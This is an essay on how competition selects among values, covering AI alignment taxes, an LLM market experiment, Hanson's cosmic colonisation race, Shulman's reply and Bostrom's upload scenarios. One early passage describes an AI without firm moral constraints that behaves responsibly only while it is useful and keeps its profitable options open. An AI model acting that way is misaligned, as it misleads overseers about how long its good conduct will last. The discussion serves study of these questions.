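# Can Goodness Compete? Selection Pressures on Moral Values in Advanced AI and the Economy

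## What the question means and the terms it needs

Whether goodness can compete is a question about what competition does to values over the long run. People who study the future of artificial intelligence ask it about AI systems, the firms and states that run them, and whatever civilisations come later. Critics of capitalism have asked versions of it for much longer. The worry, in its simplest form, is that competition rewards power, meaning the ability to gain and keep resources and influence over what happens next, and that power is different from goodness. So whenever people can give up a little goodness for a little more power, those who make the trade gain an advantage over those who refuse, who are left with almost no power after enough rounds.

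The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who analysed the problem in 2025, compares competition to an employer that allows staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive. The employer would offer none if it could find workers who didn't need it. The fear is that pleasure, beauty, leisure and care for the weak last only while they help those who value them to compete, and that under strong enough competition, people or AIs that can do without these things will replace those that can't.

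Goodness here means what is worth having for its own sake, together with conduct that respects it. The argument does not need a complete theory of the good, only the premise that "good" and "powerful" are different concepts. This premise leaves open how often the two go together in practice. For instance, honest traders may become more powerful because they attract more partners than cheats do.

Competition is harder to define, and Carlsmith lists typical features instead: agents on both sides, something scarce to fight over, a result that depends more on strategy than luck, and wins that make later wins easier. War and rivalry between firms both fit. Competitors need not fall into a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so a claim that some set of values is "uncompetitive" is always relative to a particular setting and particular rivals.

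### Three things that could win

"Goodness wins" might mean that agents with good values end up with most of the power. It might also mean that most agents behave well, even if their values aren't good, or that the world goes well no matter who runs it.

A person or an AI can behave well without having good values. A shopkeeper who cares only about money will still give correct change if customers count it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) discusses AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that an AI without firm moral constraints can behave responsibly when that is useful while keeping its other profitable options. Observers who see only the good behaviour cannot tell how long it will last.

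Good values can also fail to produce good outcomes. In AI research, alignment is the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that alignment is usually a property of one system at a time, while many of the harms come from the interactions and feedback loops of a whole society of people and machines. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of two populations that affect each other's growth. In their model, an aligned AI spends part of its resources on a service to humans. Competition among AIs can preserve some of this behaviour, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. They therefore ask separately whether alignment emerges, whether it persists, and whether it is enough.

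Outcomes can also be good without good agents, as when selfish bakers supply a town with bread. Most of the literature on the far future still focuses on agents. The reason, which Carlsmith states as an assumption, is that over very long periods good things will exist in large amounts only if reasonably powerful agents are trying to bring them about. Someone who expects selfish agents to keep producing good outcomes for that long, under any conditions, has less reason to care who holds power.

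### Labour, the values behind it, and the thing valued

Suppose parents hire a guard to protect their children at night. The guard supplies the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith uses this case to separate three things that usually go together, since most people work partly for their own benefit and according to their own values. The children are safe as long as the parents can pay and the guard does the job, even though the guard may not love them and they contribute nothing to their own defence.

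The distinction matters because human values might still compete even if people lose badly as workers. If AI systems can do every job better and more cheaply than any human, human labour will earn little unless societies severely restrict competition. Carlsmith considers this nearly true by definition, though a later conversation with an economist left him less sure that human jobs would vanish altogether. Human values could still compete as the parents' values do, because AI systems would work as people wished and the proceeds would go to whatever people care about.

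That hope has two conditions. The AI systems must really act on the wishes of the people they work for. Those people must also own something, because markets respond to wishes in proportion to the money behind them, and people without wages need some other claim on what the machines produce. People also can't delegate everything they value. Someone who values doing skilled work, or who wants citizens to do the governing themselves rather than leave it to agents, values the work itself, so being outcompeted as a worker is already a partial loss of what they value.

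The guard's wages are a further difficulty, because a rival with no children has no guard to pay. Even with perfectly loyal labour, then, what someone values can put them at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether the expense sets them back once or keeps slowing their growth, which is a matter of how selection works.

### The conditions for selection

Selection is the process by which some traits become more common because their bearers leave more successors. The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: variation (individuals differ), unequal success (the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce), and inheritance (successful parents tend to have successful offspring). While all three hold, the population changes.

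The list doesn't mention genes, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve just as well if offspring resembled their parents because of culture. The philosopher of biology Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that writers often use summaries of this kind to apply evolutionary reasoning to new areas such as cultural change. Firms, for example, copy the practices of profitable firms. The conditions fit AI fairly directly, even if no model wants to reproduce. Lo and Zhao explain that developers copy models when they deploy them or train new models on the outputs of old ones, training introduces variation, and the models compete for computing power, capital and attention.

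Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, even though the slower strain is also growing and neither takes anything from the other. Selection can therefore reduce a group's share of the world's wealth while the group grows richer.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, designed an experiment with all three conditions. Each run began with twenty agents that had to solve the same arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents were copies of one language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. When an agent ran out of money, it left the market, and a new agent took its place with a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the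 five most profitable survivors.

In one version of the market, wrong answers carried a heavy fine, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, wrong answers carried no fine but agents paid for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have been scheming. As a control, the researchers removed agents at random, which kept variation and inheritance but took away unequal success. Accuracy there went from 38% to 67%, a change that was indistinguishable from chance over ten runs. If the rewording had any tendency of its own, it was towards better answers, and the effect of charging for tokens was strong enough to reverse it.

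Accuracy declined in that second market because careful working takes tokens and tokens cost money, even though nobody paid for wrong answers. The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew of this link, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is. The worry about goodness depends on the same mechanism. A good trait can disappear without any rival opposing it, because it uses a resource that affects who wins the competition.

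### Compounding and one-off disadvantages

Suppose that agents with good values begin with 99% of all resources and everyone else has 1%. In each period, the good agents' holdings grow by a factor 1% smaller than their rivals' do. The ratio of the good agents' holdings to everyone else's starts at 99 and is 99 × 0.99ᵗ after t periods. The good agents' share falls slowly at first, to about 97% after 100 periods and 93% after 200. It reaches half after about 457 periods and 1% after another 457.

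Now suppose the good agents grow exactly as fast as their rivals but once lose 10% of what they own. Their 99 units become 89.1 while their rivals still have 1, so their share falls to 98.9% and stays there forever. That loss reduces their share as much as ten or eleven periods of the 1% disadvantage. A single loss would have to destroy nearly 99% of their holdings to bring their share down to half.

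Lewontin's review applies the same arithmetic to evening primroses, in which pollen carrying one version of a certain gene fertilises 2.7 times as often as pollen carrying the other. If nothing opposed it, that advantage would cut the ratio of the inferior version to the superior one tenfold in 2.3 generations. With a 1% disadvantage, the same change takes about 229 periods. Lo and Zhao show more generally that a type with a higher long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers a slower one by any given factor. Lewontin also concluded that biologists should expect to find such an inferior gene in nature only where something opposes the trend, such as selection at another level, among whole organisms rather than pollen grains.

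A recurring expense may reduce a group's long-run share of wealth no more than a single loss would. Suppose a group has 100 units that would grow by 3% per period, and it spends a fixed 0.3 units every period on something it values. Its long-run share is the same as if it had lost 10 units on the first day and then spent nothing, because the expense stays the same size while the group's wealth grows. If the group instead spends 0.3% of its holdings each period, the first expense is the same, but later expenses grow with its wealth and the disadvantage compounds. If its rivals reinvest that fraction, a group that starts with 99% of the world's wealth would fall to half after roughly 1,575 periods. Parents who want to keep a fixed number of children safe can therefore do so indefinitely with a limited loss of share, while people who want a constant fraction of everything to go to good ends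 will keep losing share to such rivals.

Good agents can lose share and still grow much richer. If the rivals in the 457-period example grow by 3% per period, the good agents grow by just under 2%, and by the time their share has fallen to half, they own more than seven thousand times what they started with. Losing share is a serious problem if total resources are finite, or if a rival that has grown large enough can take the rest, but not if the rivals leave the good agents alone.

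The growth rate that decides these contests is the average of the logarithm of growth, which Lo and Zhao use instead of the ordinary average. It gives heavy weight to disasters. An agent that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% in each period grows by 5% on average, but one good period and one bad one leave it with 80% of what it had. Over time it falls behind an agent that doesn't grow at all. So recklessness can also be a compounding disadvantage, and a scruple that slows growth in ordinary times may raise growth over time if it protects against ruin.

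### Waste that nobody wants, and advantages that somebody does

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how competition can make everyone worse off. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a choice. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

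The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the payoffs: 5 is the temptation to defect alone, 3 the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 the punishment for mutual defection, and 0 the sucker's payoff. If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row either way, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 1, when both could have had 3. Only the order of the payoffs matters. Each player does worse by their own standards, so the conclusion does not depend on weighing one player's gains against the other's losses.

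A negative-sum dynamic is competition that leaves every participant worse off, by its own standards, than some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both countries would rather hold smaller arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. The remedy is coordination, through treaties, inspections or other commitments that each side can trust. This is often very difficult, but nobody favors the bad outcome, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology for bargaining and commitment will help.

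Now suppose Column likes conflict, or likes building weapons, and values mutual defection at 4 instead of 1, with the other payoffs unchanged. Both players still defect, and an observer would see the same arms race. But moving to mutual cooperation would now lower Column's payoff by a point, so the players would no longer both prefer an agreement to cooperate. Row, who still gets only 1 from mutual defection, could offer Column something extra to stop, but would be bargaining from a weaker position.

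This second problem is a value asymmetry, a competitive disadvantage that comes from the content of an agent's values even when everyone is equally skilled and nothing is wasted. An agent that refuses to lie gives up anything it could have gained by lying. One that protects frail dependants has a vulnerability that its enemies lack, and one that stops to reflect may act later than its rivals. Power-maximisers, which value growth and resources for their own sake, are the extreme case and appear most often in arguments about a race to settle space. The opposing view, called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that a group with good values and equal resources can match any strategy a rival uses to gain influence.

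Coordination among all parties does not remove a value asymmetry, because the party with the advantage does not want to give it up. The others can try to stop such rivals from arising or growing strong, which is much more alarming than making a treaty. It is uncertain how often they would need to do this. Good values have to compete only with the rivals that actually arise, not with every set of values someone could imagine beating them, and many actual rivals will also have scruples and dependants.

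### The alignment tax

A third kind of disadvantage in discussions of AI, the alignment tax, is easy to confuse with value asymmetry. It is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike divides it into worse performance than an unaligned system, the money and effort spent on alignment, and the delay before the system is ready for release. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can sustain only a small alignment tax.

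Researchers can measure the performance part. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the "safety tax" as the drop in a reasoning model's reasoning performance after safety training. Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. If a model's score on a reasoning test falls from 80 to 76 after safety training, the safety tax is 4 points. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the alignment tax, in 2021, and lists later work that found a trade-off between safety and reasoning, along with several methods for reducing it.

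The tax is not inevitable. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that the evidence, which comes from studies that measure rather different things, does not justify assuming an unavoidable loss. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) even raises the possibility of an "alignment subsidy", in which training a system to follow the law also makes it more capable. Some of the methods that developers use to align language models have already had a similar effect, making the models more useful.

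A value asymmetry would remain even if there were no alignment tax. If engineers could give any AI any goal, instantly and at no cost, an honest AI would cost a company nothing extra and would reason as well as any other. It would still turn down every profitable deal that required a lie. Reasoning tests would not measure the lost profit, because solving a mathematics problem never requires deceiving a customer.

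## The race to settle space, from 1998

Some early arguments about how competition affects values over very long periods came from astronomers who wondered why nobody has found signs of extraterrestrial civilisations. In two of these arguments, selection favours goodness. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves with their own weapons before they can settle many stars. A year later Michael Papagiannis argued that the distances between stars limit growth, and that only civilisations which replace material growth with other goals will survive this limit.

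In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quoted both and reached a much bleaker conclusion. He argued that the colonists at the front of an expanding wave of colonies would be descended from those who put everything into getting further, whatever the first settlers had valued.

### Why the frontier selects for speed

In Hanson's model, stars are oases in almost empty space. A "seed" is a craft that can land at an oasis and build a colony from local materials. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds. Nothing travels faster than light, and everyone has the same technology, which has stopped improving. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first to arrive keeps it. Colonies act independently, and their values either differ from the start or can change. These assumptions meet Lewontin's three conditions, since colonies vary, some strategies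 keep up with the frontier better than others, and daughter colonies inherit their parent's strategy.

Leaving out some fixed costs and delays, the central equation is short. A colony that grows for s years has resources R(s), and each seed costs C, so it can launch R(s)/C seeds. Of every A(x) seeds sent a distance x, one survives on average. Each colony therefore founds

G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

new colonies. With seeds that fly at speed v, a generation takes s + x/v years and moves the lineage forward by x.

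Suppose a colony can launch 1,024 seeds after 50 years, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the remaining seeds fail in every light-year. A cautious lineage aims for stars 5 light-years away. Its flights take 10 years and 32 seeds survive, so it multiplies 32-fold every 60 years. A hasty lineage aims for stars 10 light-years away, and only one seed survives the 20-year flight. After 420 years the cautious lineage has advanced 35 light-years and the hasty one 60, so only the hasty lineage is at the frontier, even though it hasn't multiplied at all.

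Hanson's first result is that the frontier stabilizes only when G equals 1 and each colony has exactly one surviving successor, with all its other seeds lost on the way. While G is above 1, a lineage can still get ahead by trading some of its growth for speed.

Frontier colonists sometimes wait before leaving. In the example, each doubling of the number of seeds extends their reach by one light-year, so a colony should stay while doublings come quickly. Hanson shows that when the risk per light-year is constant, frontier colonists launch only after local growth begins to slow. They would also devote enormous resources to making seeds sturdier. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the risk per light-year raises the chance to one in a million, so each sturdier seed is worth a million plain ones.

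The colonists at the front need not want speed for its own sake, because slower ones fall behind. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) describes the resulting colonies as devoting few resources to luxuries when those resources could go to growth or travel, and as ignoring what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Hanson adds that such colonists might still find value and happiness in their lives, as poor farmers and wild animals may now.

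### What the wave leaves behind

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so in the end the behaviour of those who fall back matters more than that of the leaders. In Hanson's model, those who fall back keep their ancestors' preferences, and almost nobody stays in one place to build a lasting civilisation. They spend longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones, because others have taken the best, but they are still trying to catch up. If a mass launch has slowed growth at an oasis, whoever remains wants to leave as soon as possible.

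Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonisation wave uses up whatever supports fast growth, but it may leave most starlight and most of the mass of stars, because projects to collect them take too long to yield a return. Hanson offered this as one explanation for a survey of 230 nearby stars, which had found that less than 1% of each star's light was being intercepted. A wave might already have passed by and moved on.

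If so much remains, slower colonists with other values might follow and use it. Hanson acknowledged this gap in the model. A second wave from the same origin that moved at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the volume (0.79³ is 0.49). In an online exchange in March 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions and leave their interiors mostly unaffected. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay unaffected for long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

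The model also assumes that nobody coordinates the colonists. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson allows that a strong central government could in principle hold every colony to one standard personality for a million years. He makes a modest claim for the assumptions together, giving them at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants, though later writers often treat the argument as the default.

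### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, replied with a thought experiment about two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding into an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little welfare, or even suffering. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, little could be done. But if the two civilisations split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

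Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can postpone pursuing what they value. They would expand at nearly full speed until they had reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then turn their resources to welfare.

The plan requires every probe to carry an instruction to make the switch. A self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggested that directives about welfare might add a billionth to that. They could be as brief as an order to obey messages that arrive later. Since engines, fuel, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data, the directives might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would then fall 0.01 light-years behind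 and arrive less than four days late.

The Eudaimonians lose little territory because of this lag. Suppose the two home systems are 10 light-years apart and all probes fly at almost the speed of light. Without the lag, each side would be first to reach the half of the distant galaxies that is closer to it. The lag makes the Eudaimonians lose only galaxies that are nearly the same distance from both homes, which reduces their share at the far edge from 50% to 49.95%. Shulman expected random events such as collisions with debris to matter far more.

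A disadvantage of one part in a trillion would decide the race if it went on forever. After a trillion trillion light-years, the lag would be a trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded their rivals long before. But the race ends before so small a disadvantage can add up, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe can follow. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 15 billion light-years for a probe travelling at the speed of light, and about 4 billion for one that starts at half that speed and never accelerates again.

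The number of generations matters as well as the distance. Hanson's colonists hop between nearby stars, so selection acts over a great many generations. Sandberg points out that a civilisation could instead use a small part of one solar system to send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe could then settle the stars around it. This would take very few generations. A disadvantage of one part in a trillion per generation would take about 4.6 trillion generations to cut a 99% share to half. Hanson's 2008 chapter rules out such long flights by assumption, so much of the disagreement depends on whether a probe can reliably cross millions of light-years without stopping.

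Values might also change on the way, as genes do when living things copy them with errors and selection acts on the results. Shulman replied that computers can store redundant copies of an instruction, compare them and correct the differences. Suppose a probe keeps three copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given position. A majority vote fails only if at least two copies have an error there, which happens about three times in a trillion. More copies and better codes reduce this further. Error correction protects the stored text of a goal, but it would not stop a learning mind from reinterpreting the goal, or the mind's makers from changing it on purpose.

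### The price of keeping up

The directives may take almost no resources, but matching the Locusts' speed could use up a lot of mass. Sandberg derives a formula for an ideal launch, in which a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to accelerate them. The probes' speed is c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. Burning half of the mass gives 87% of the speed of light, burning 90% gives 99.5%, and burning 99% gives 99.995%. Going from 90% to 99% leaves a tenth as much mass for probes and adds only half a percent to their speed. Over 10 billion light-years, though, half a percent is a lead of about 50 million years, so the Eudaimonians can't stop at 90% if the Locusts burn 99%.

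Dust and radiation may limit how many resources the competing sides burn for speed. A grain of dust can destroy a fast probe that would have survived at a lower speed, so once both sides fly as fast as their probes can withstand, neither gains by burning more. If probes go directly to distant galaxies, the burning also happens at a few launch sites instead of at every star.

Shulman accepted that the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed early on, since this would increase the amount they could eventually turn into worthwhile lives. But the benefit shrinks as the universe fills up. A colony in one of the last galaxies to be settled has nowhere further to send probes, so it has no reason to burn resources for speed. These late colonies hold a large share of all the resources, because about half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius. Locusts there would keep burning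 resources for negligible gains. In one of Shulman's examples, they dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that might help the frontier move a trillionth faster for a while.

Hanson largely agreed when he answered in the comments. He wrote that a group that controls a large fraction of the initial frontier can end up with a large fraction of the unburned resources. To do so, it must compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for its own ends only once the oasis is too far behind the frontier to affect it. That takes a great deal of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

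Hanson's condition about the initial frontier matters in an open race between two groups from the same species. In Sandberg's analysis, the group with more resources can send probes as heavy as its rival's to all the same destinations, but faster, and so take everything unless both sides have reached the speed limit. Shulman's even split therefore depends on the two civilisations starting out about equally strong. A larger Eudaimonian civilisation would get more than half, and a smaller one could lose everything even if its values were no handicap.

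### Whether settled systems can be held

Postponing welfare works only if the Eudaimonians still hold their systems when they are ready to enjoy them. A commenter objected in 2012 that if defending a system takes all its resources, nothing is left for welfare. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He granted that the need for defence could spoil very long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years for a colder universe in which computing takes less energy, but said the owners could at least use their resources quickly.

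The issue is whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can easily protect them from others. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that it is, at least against invasion. Sandberg adds that a civilisation that can turn matter into energy could deter invaders, because it could destroy its own resources before losing them, and an invader would then use up resources on the war and gain nothing. This deterrent works against invaders who want to own things, but it is less reassuring against Locusts, who may be happy to see the resources destroyed.

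The physical case for defence rests mostly on distance. An attack on the Milky Way from Andromeda would have to cross 2.5 million light-years. A laser would give no warning, but the attackers would have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it would miss anything that had changed course unpredictably in those 5 million years. A projectile could steer towards a moving target, but at 90% of the speed of light it would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. In a 2026 account of the argument, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, explains that defenders wouldn't have to destroy the projectile. They could use lasers to blind its sensors and nudge it off course, so that it flies past into empty space.

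An invasion fleet has to stop, and its braking engines would shine towards the defenders. Braking also takes a lot of fuel. By Sandberg's formula, a ship that must stop from 87% of the speed of light has to weigh at least 3.7 times as much as its payload at launch with a perfect engine, and more than 60,000 times as much with a fusion rocket. Settlers need just as much fuel per gram of payload, but they can send a few grams to an empty galaxy, while invaders have to overcome an established industry. Defenders have less of an advantage at short range, because civilisations at neighbouring stars can fire on each other using information only a few years old.

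In a discussion of Carlsmith's 2025 talk, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the probability of defence dominance at perhaps 80%. He inferred that leaving Locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation, which assumes that all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and none if defenders do. Greenblatt based the 80% on judgement rather than a model, and agreed that precautions would be necessary while the matter was uncertain. Carlsmith said in the talk that people often tell him they are confident about this, and he seemed surprised that anyone could be.

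A reply in the same discussion pointed out that the most efficient structures in space may be vulnerable to attack. A swarm of collectors around a star, for example, has to follow the star, whose path an enemy can predict for millions of years. To be safe, a civilisation might have to scatter into small habitats that keep changing course. It would then capture energy less efficiently, and its minds would think more slowly because their parts were further apart. Defence would still succeed, but it would severely limit anyone who wanted to build something large and keep it.

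Defence dominance also protects whoever is already there. If the settlers of one system turn cruel, their neighbours will lack the resources to intervene. If early arrivals keep what they take, arriving early becomes more valuable, which intensifies the race.

### Vacuum decay

According to some physical theories, empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower state. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. No shield or evasive manoeuvre would protect against it.

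Greenblatt thought it about 40% likely that agents in our universe could trigger vacuum decay, based on what he had heard from the best-informed people he had heard from. He treated this separately from defence dominance because the attacker gains no resources. But he thought it could destroy about as much value as Locusts, since someone who controlled very little could ruin everything unless policing was effective everywhere.

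Shulman's reasoning shows that good agents can keep a large share of the universe, but it doesn't help with vacuum decay, which even the agent with the smallest share could cause. Few agents would want vacuum decay, but threatening to cause it might be useful for extortion. Another participant in the discussion suggested that an agent that wants to use its resources quickly might trigger decay in the middle of its own territory to make the territory less valuable to patient rivals. The surrounding shell would still last long enough for the agent's own purposes. Greenblatt agreed that this was possible in principle. The danger will shrink in about 100 billion years, when, by Sandberg's figures, cosmic expansion will have cut galaxy clusters off from one another, so that decay beginning in one could not reach the others.

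### The cost of a pause before launch

Shulman's two civilisations start at about the same time. Greenblatt worried that a race to launch could penalise people who want to reflect first and make it harder to put precautions against Locusts or vacuum decay in place everywhere.

If the homes are again 10 light-years apart and all probes fly at nearly the speed of light, pausing for a year to think before launching reduces the Eudaimonians' share of the distant galaxies from 50% to 45%. A five-year pause reduces it to 25%, and after a ten-year pause they arrive second everywhere. The one-year pause loses them about a hundred times as much as the directives in Shulman's calculation.

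Two considerations weaken this result. If arrival times vary at random by thousands of years, a decade's delay hardly matters, though a pause of many thousands of years still would. Waiting can also lead to an earlier arrival if technology improves enough in the meantime. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait. Groups whose technology is still improving therefore have a selfish reason to wait, and they can reflect while they do. Once their technology has matured, further reflection only delays them.

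Shulman's probes offer a partial solution, because they can leave at once with orders to obey later messages, which gives their makers time to decide what to do with the galaxies. But the makers would still have to decide early whether to launch, and that decision may need the most thought.

The pressure to launch early is strongest for those with the fewest resources. Sandberg notes that a weaker group expects to lose an open race at technological maturity, so a secret early launch may be its best chance. One such group could start the race. Hanson thinks the crucial era for coordination falls at about this time. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and the fastest colonists are far enough away, threats and rewards from home arrive too late to influence them.

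## Whether competition would remove consciousness and enjoyment, from 2004

Hanson accepted that colonists who had given up every luxury to stay at the frontier might still find value and happiness in their lives. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered what would happen if competition also reshaped their minds. He described two ways in which a civilisation could grow richer and more complex until nobody in it enjoyed anything. He didn't predict either outcome, but he wanted to undermine the belief that we can trust evolution to produce good results.

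### The record of progress

Life on Earth began with simple replicators and has produced animals with minds, language and science. In the past few centuries people have become much richer and longer-lived. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that this record is a good reason to expect such progress to continue. The term refers to Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

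One objection is that the record may be due to luck. Suppose life dies out before intelligence evolves on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins. The inhabitants of the one remaining planet will look back on an unbroken rise from single cells to themselves. If intelligence had arisen on all 1,000 planets, the inhabitants of each would see the same thing. Both hypotheses predict the record we have, so it can't favour the optimistic one. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because only planets with observers can supply the evidence. He adds that a much closer study of evolutionary history might get around this problem.

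His other objection is that a trend can end. Even if evolution was bound to produce conscious minds, it might not keep them. Growing complexity wouldn't protect them either, since a system can become more complex while the experiences inside it disappear.

### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, which are working software copies of human brains. Engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, called modules, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload can then rent a first-rate arithmetic module to do its accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and makes its decisions. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so the standard spreads. Some uploads still do everything themselves, like people who grow their own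 vegetables, but more efficient uploads gradually outcompete them.

Each purchase serves the buyer's goals, yet the result may be a network of specialised services with no person left in it. Bostrom points out that most people don't believe a company has feelings beyond those of its staff, or that a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms anyone if the rest then works better. If the most efficient units of a future economy are much larger than a human mind, much smaller, or very differently built, they might all lack experience. Bostrom doesn't object to machines as such, and thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a conscious human. He calls a society of unconscious machines a "Disneyland with no children" in a passage from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Slate Star Codex Abridged quotes.

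The scenario depends on the economic assumption that modules can be combined without much tailoring. Firms do some work themselves because finding, instructing and checking an outside supplier would cost more than it saves. Similarly, modules might need so much tailoring to one another that the most efficient bundle is about as large as a human mind. Bostrom grants this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds suit the limits of neurons, and those limits disappear once engineers can copy modules at will and link them with fast connections.

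The same fast connections weaken the comparison with companies. Employees exchange a few words per second, while linked modules could exchange information as quickly as the regions of a single brain. If such fast exchange makes a brain conscious, a colony of modules might be conscious too.

In the second scenario, consciousness survives without enjoyment. People love jokes, games, music, friendship and sport for their own sake because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The fittest mind in a future economy might do dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

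### Why present comfort may not last

This prediction seems to contradict two centuries of rising living standards. Bostrom answers that present conditions are an evolutionary disequilibrium, in which human desires have not caught up with a changed environment. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Few men do, because people mostly want sex and family life rather than reproductive success in the abstract, and contraception lets them have sex without having children.

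Low fertility helps explain why people are comfortable. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when workers' conditions improved, more of their children would survive, until population growth pushed incomes back down to subsistence. Average income can rise only if the economy grows faster than the population (Bostrom 2009). The economy has done so since the industrial revolution, partly because people chose smaller families.

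If technology and society stood still, selection would slowly undo this. People who wanted many children, or who rejected birth control, would leave more descendants. Culture could act faster than genes. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes contraception and whose women had nine children on average. Collins and Page (2018) added inheritance to a population forecast in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*. The United Nations assumes that fertility in rich countries will settle around a long-term average, but in Collins and Page's model it tends to rise, because children from large families make up a growing share of the population and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more children. In *Future Fertility*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson also warns against using our present wishes to predict how many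 children our descendants will want.

The genetic part of this pressure is weak. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (2026) cites an estimate that genes account for about 15% of the variation in fertility. Suppose people have two children on average, with a variance of two. The average child then has a parent with three children, one more than the average person has, and about 15% of that difference passes to the next generation. Average fertility would rise by 0.15 children per generation, or about one child every two centuries. Culture can act faster, but children can leave the culture they were raised in. If couples in a strict community have four children and half adopt the majority's way of life, the community only replaces itself.

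The disequilibrium could last for centuries among biological humans, but minds that can copy themselves would end it much sooner. An upload or an AI could almost instantly make a copy that was already an adult. Bostrom suggests that such a population could double within days. If one upload's copies doubled every week, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 weeks. Even if the economy doubled every four weeks, the population would grow sixteenfold over those four weeks, so income per head would fall to an eighth of what it was.

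Settling space would not solve the problem, because exponential population growth eventually overtakes polynomial growth in resources, however slow the doubling. If colonists expand in all directions at the speed of light, the volume they control grows with the cube of time. Between the 100th and the 200th year, their resources would grow eightfold. A population that doubled only once a year would grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, over the same century.

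Uploads would keep copying themselves until one more copy could not earn enough to pay for the computer it ran on. Average income would then be close to subsistence, which is the Malthusian condition. This could happen even if most uploads did not want copies, because a few that did would supply the growth. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let all of them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt.

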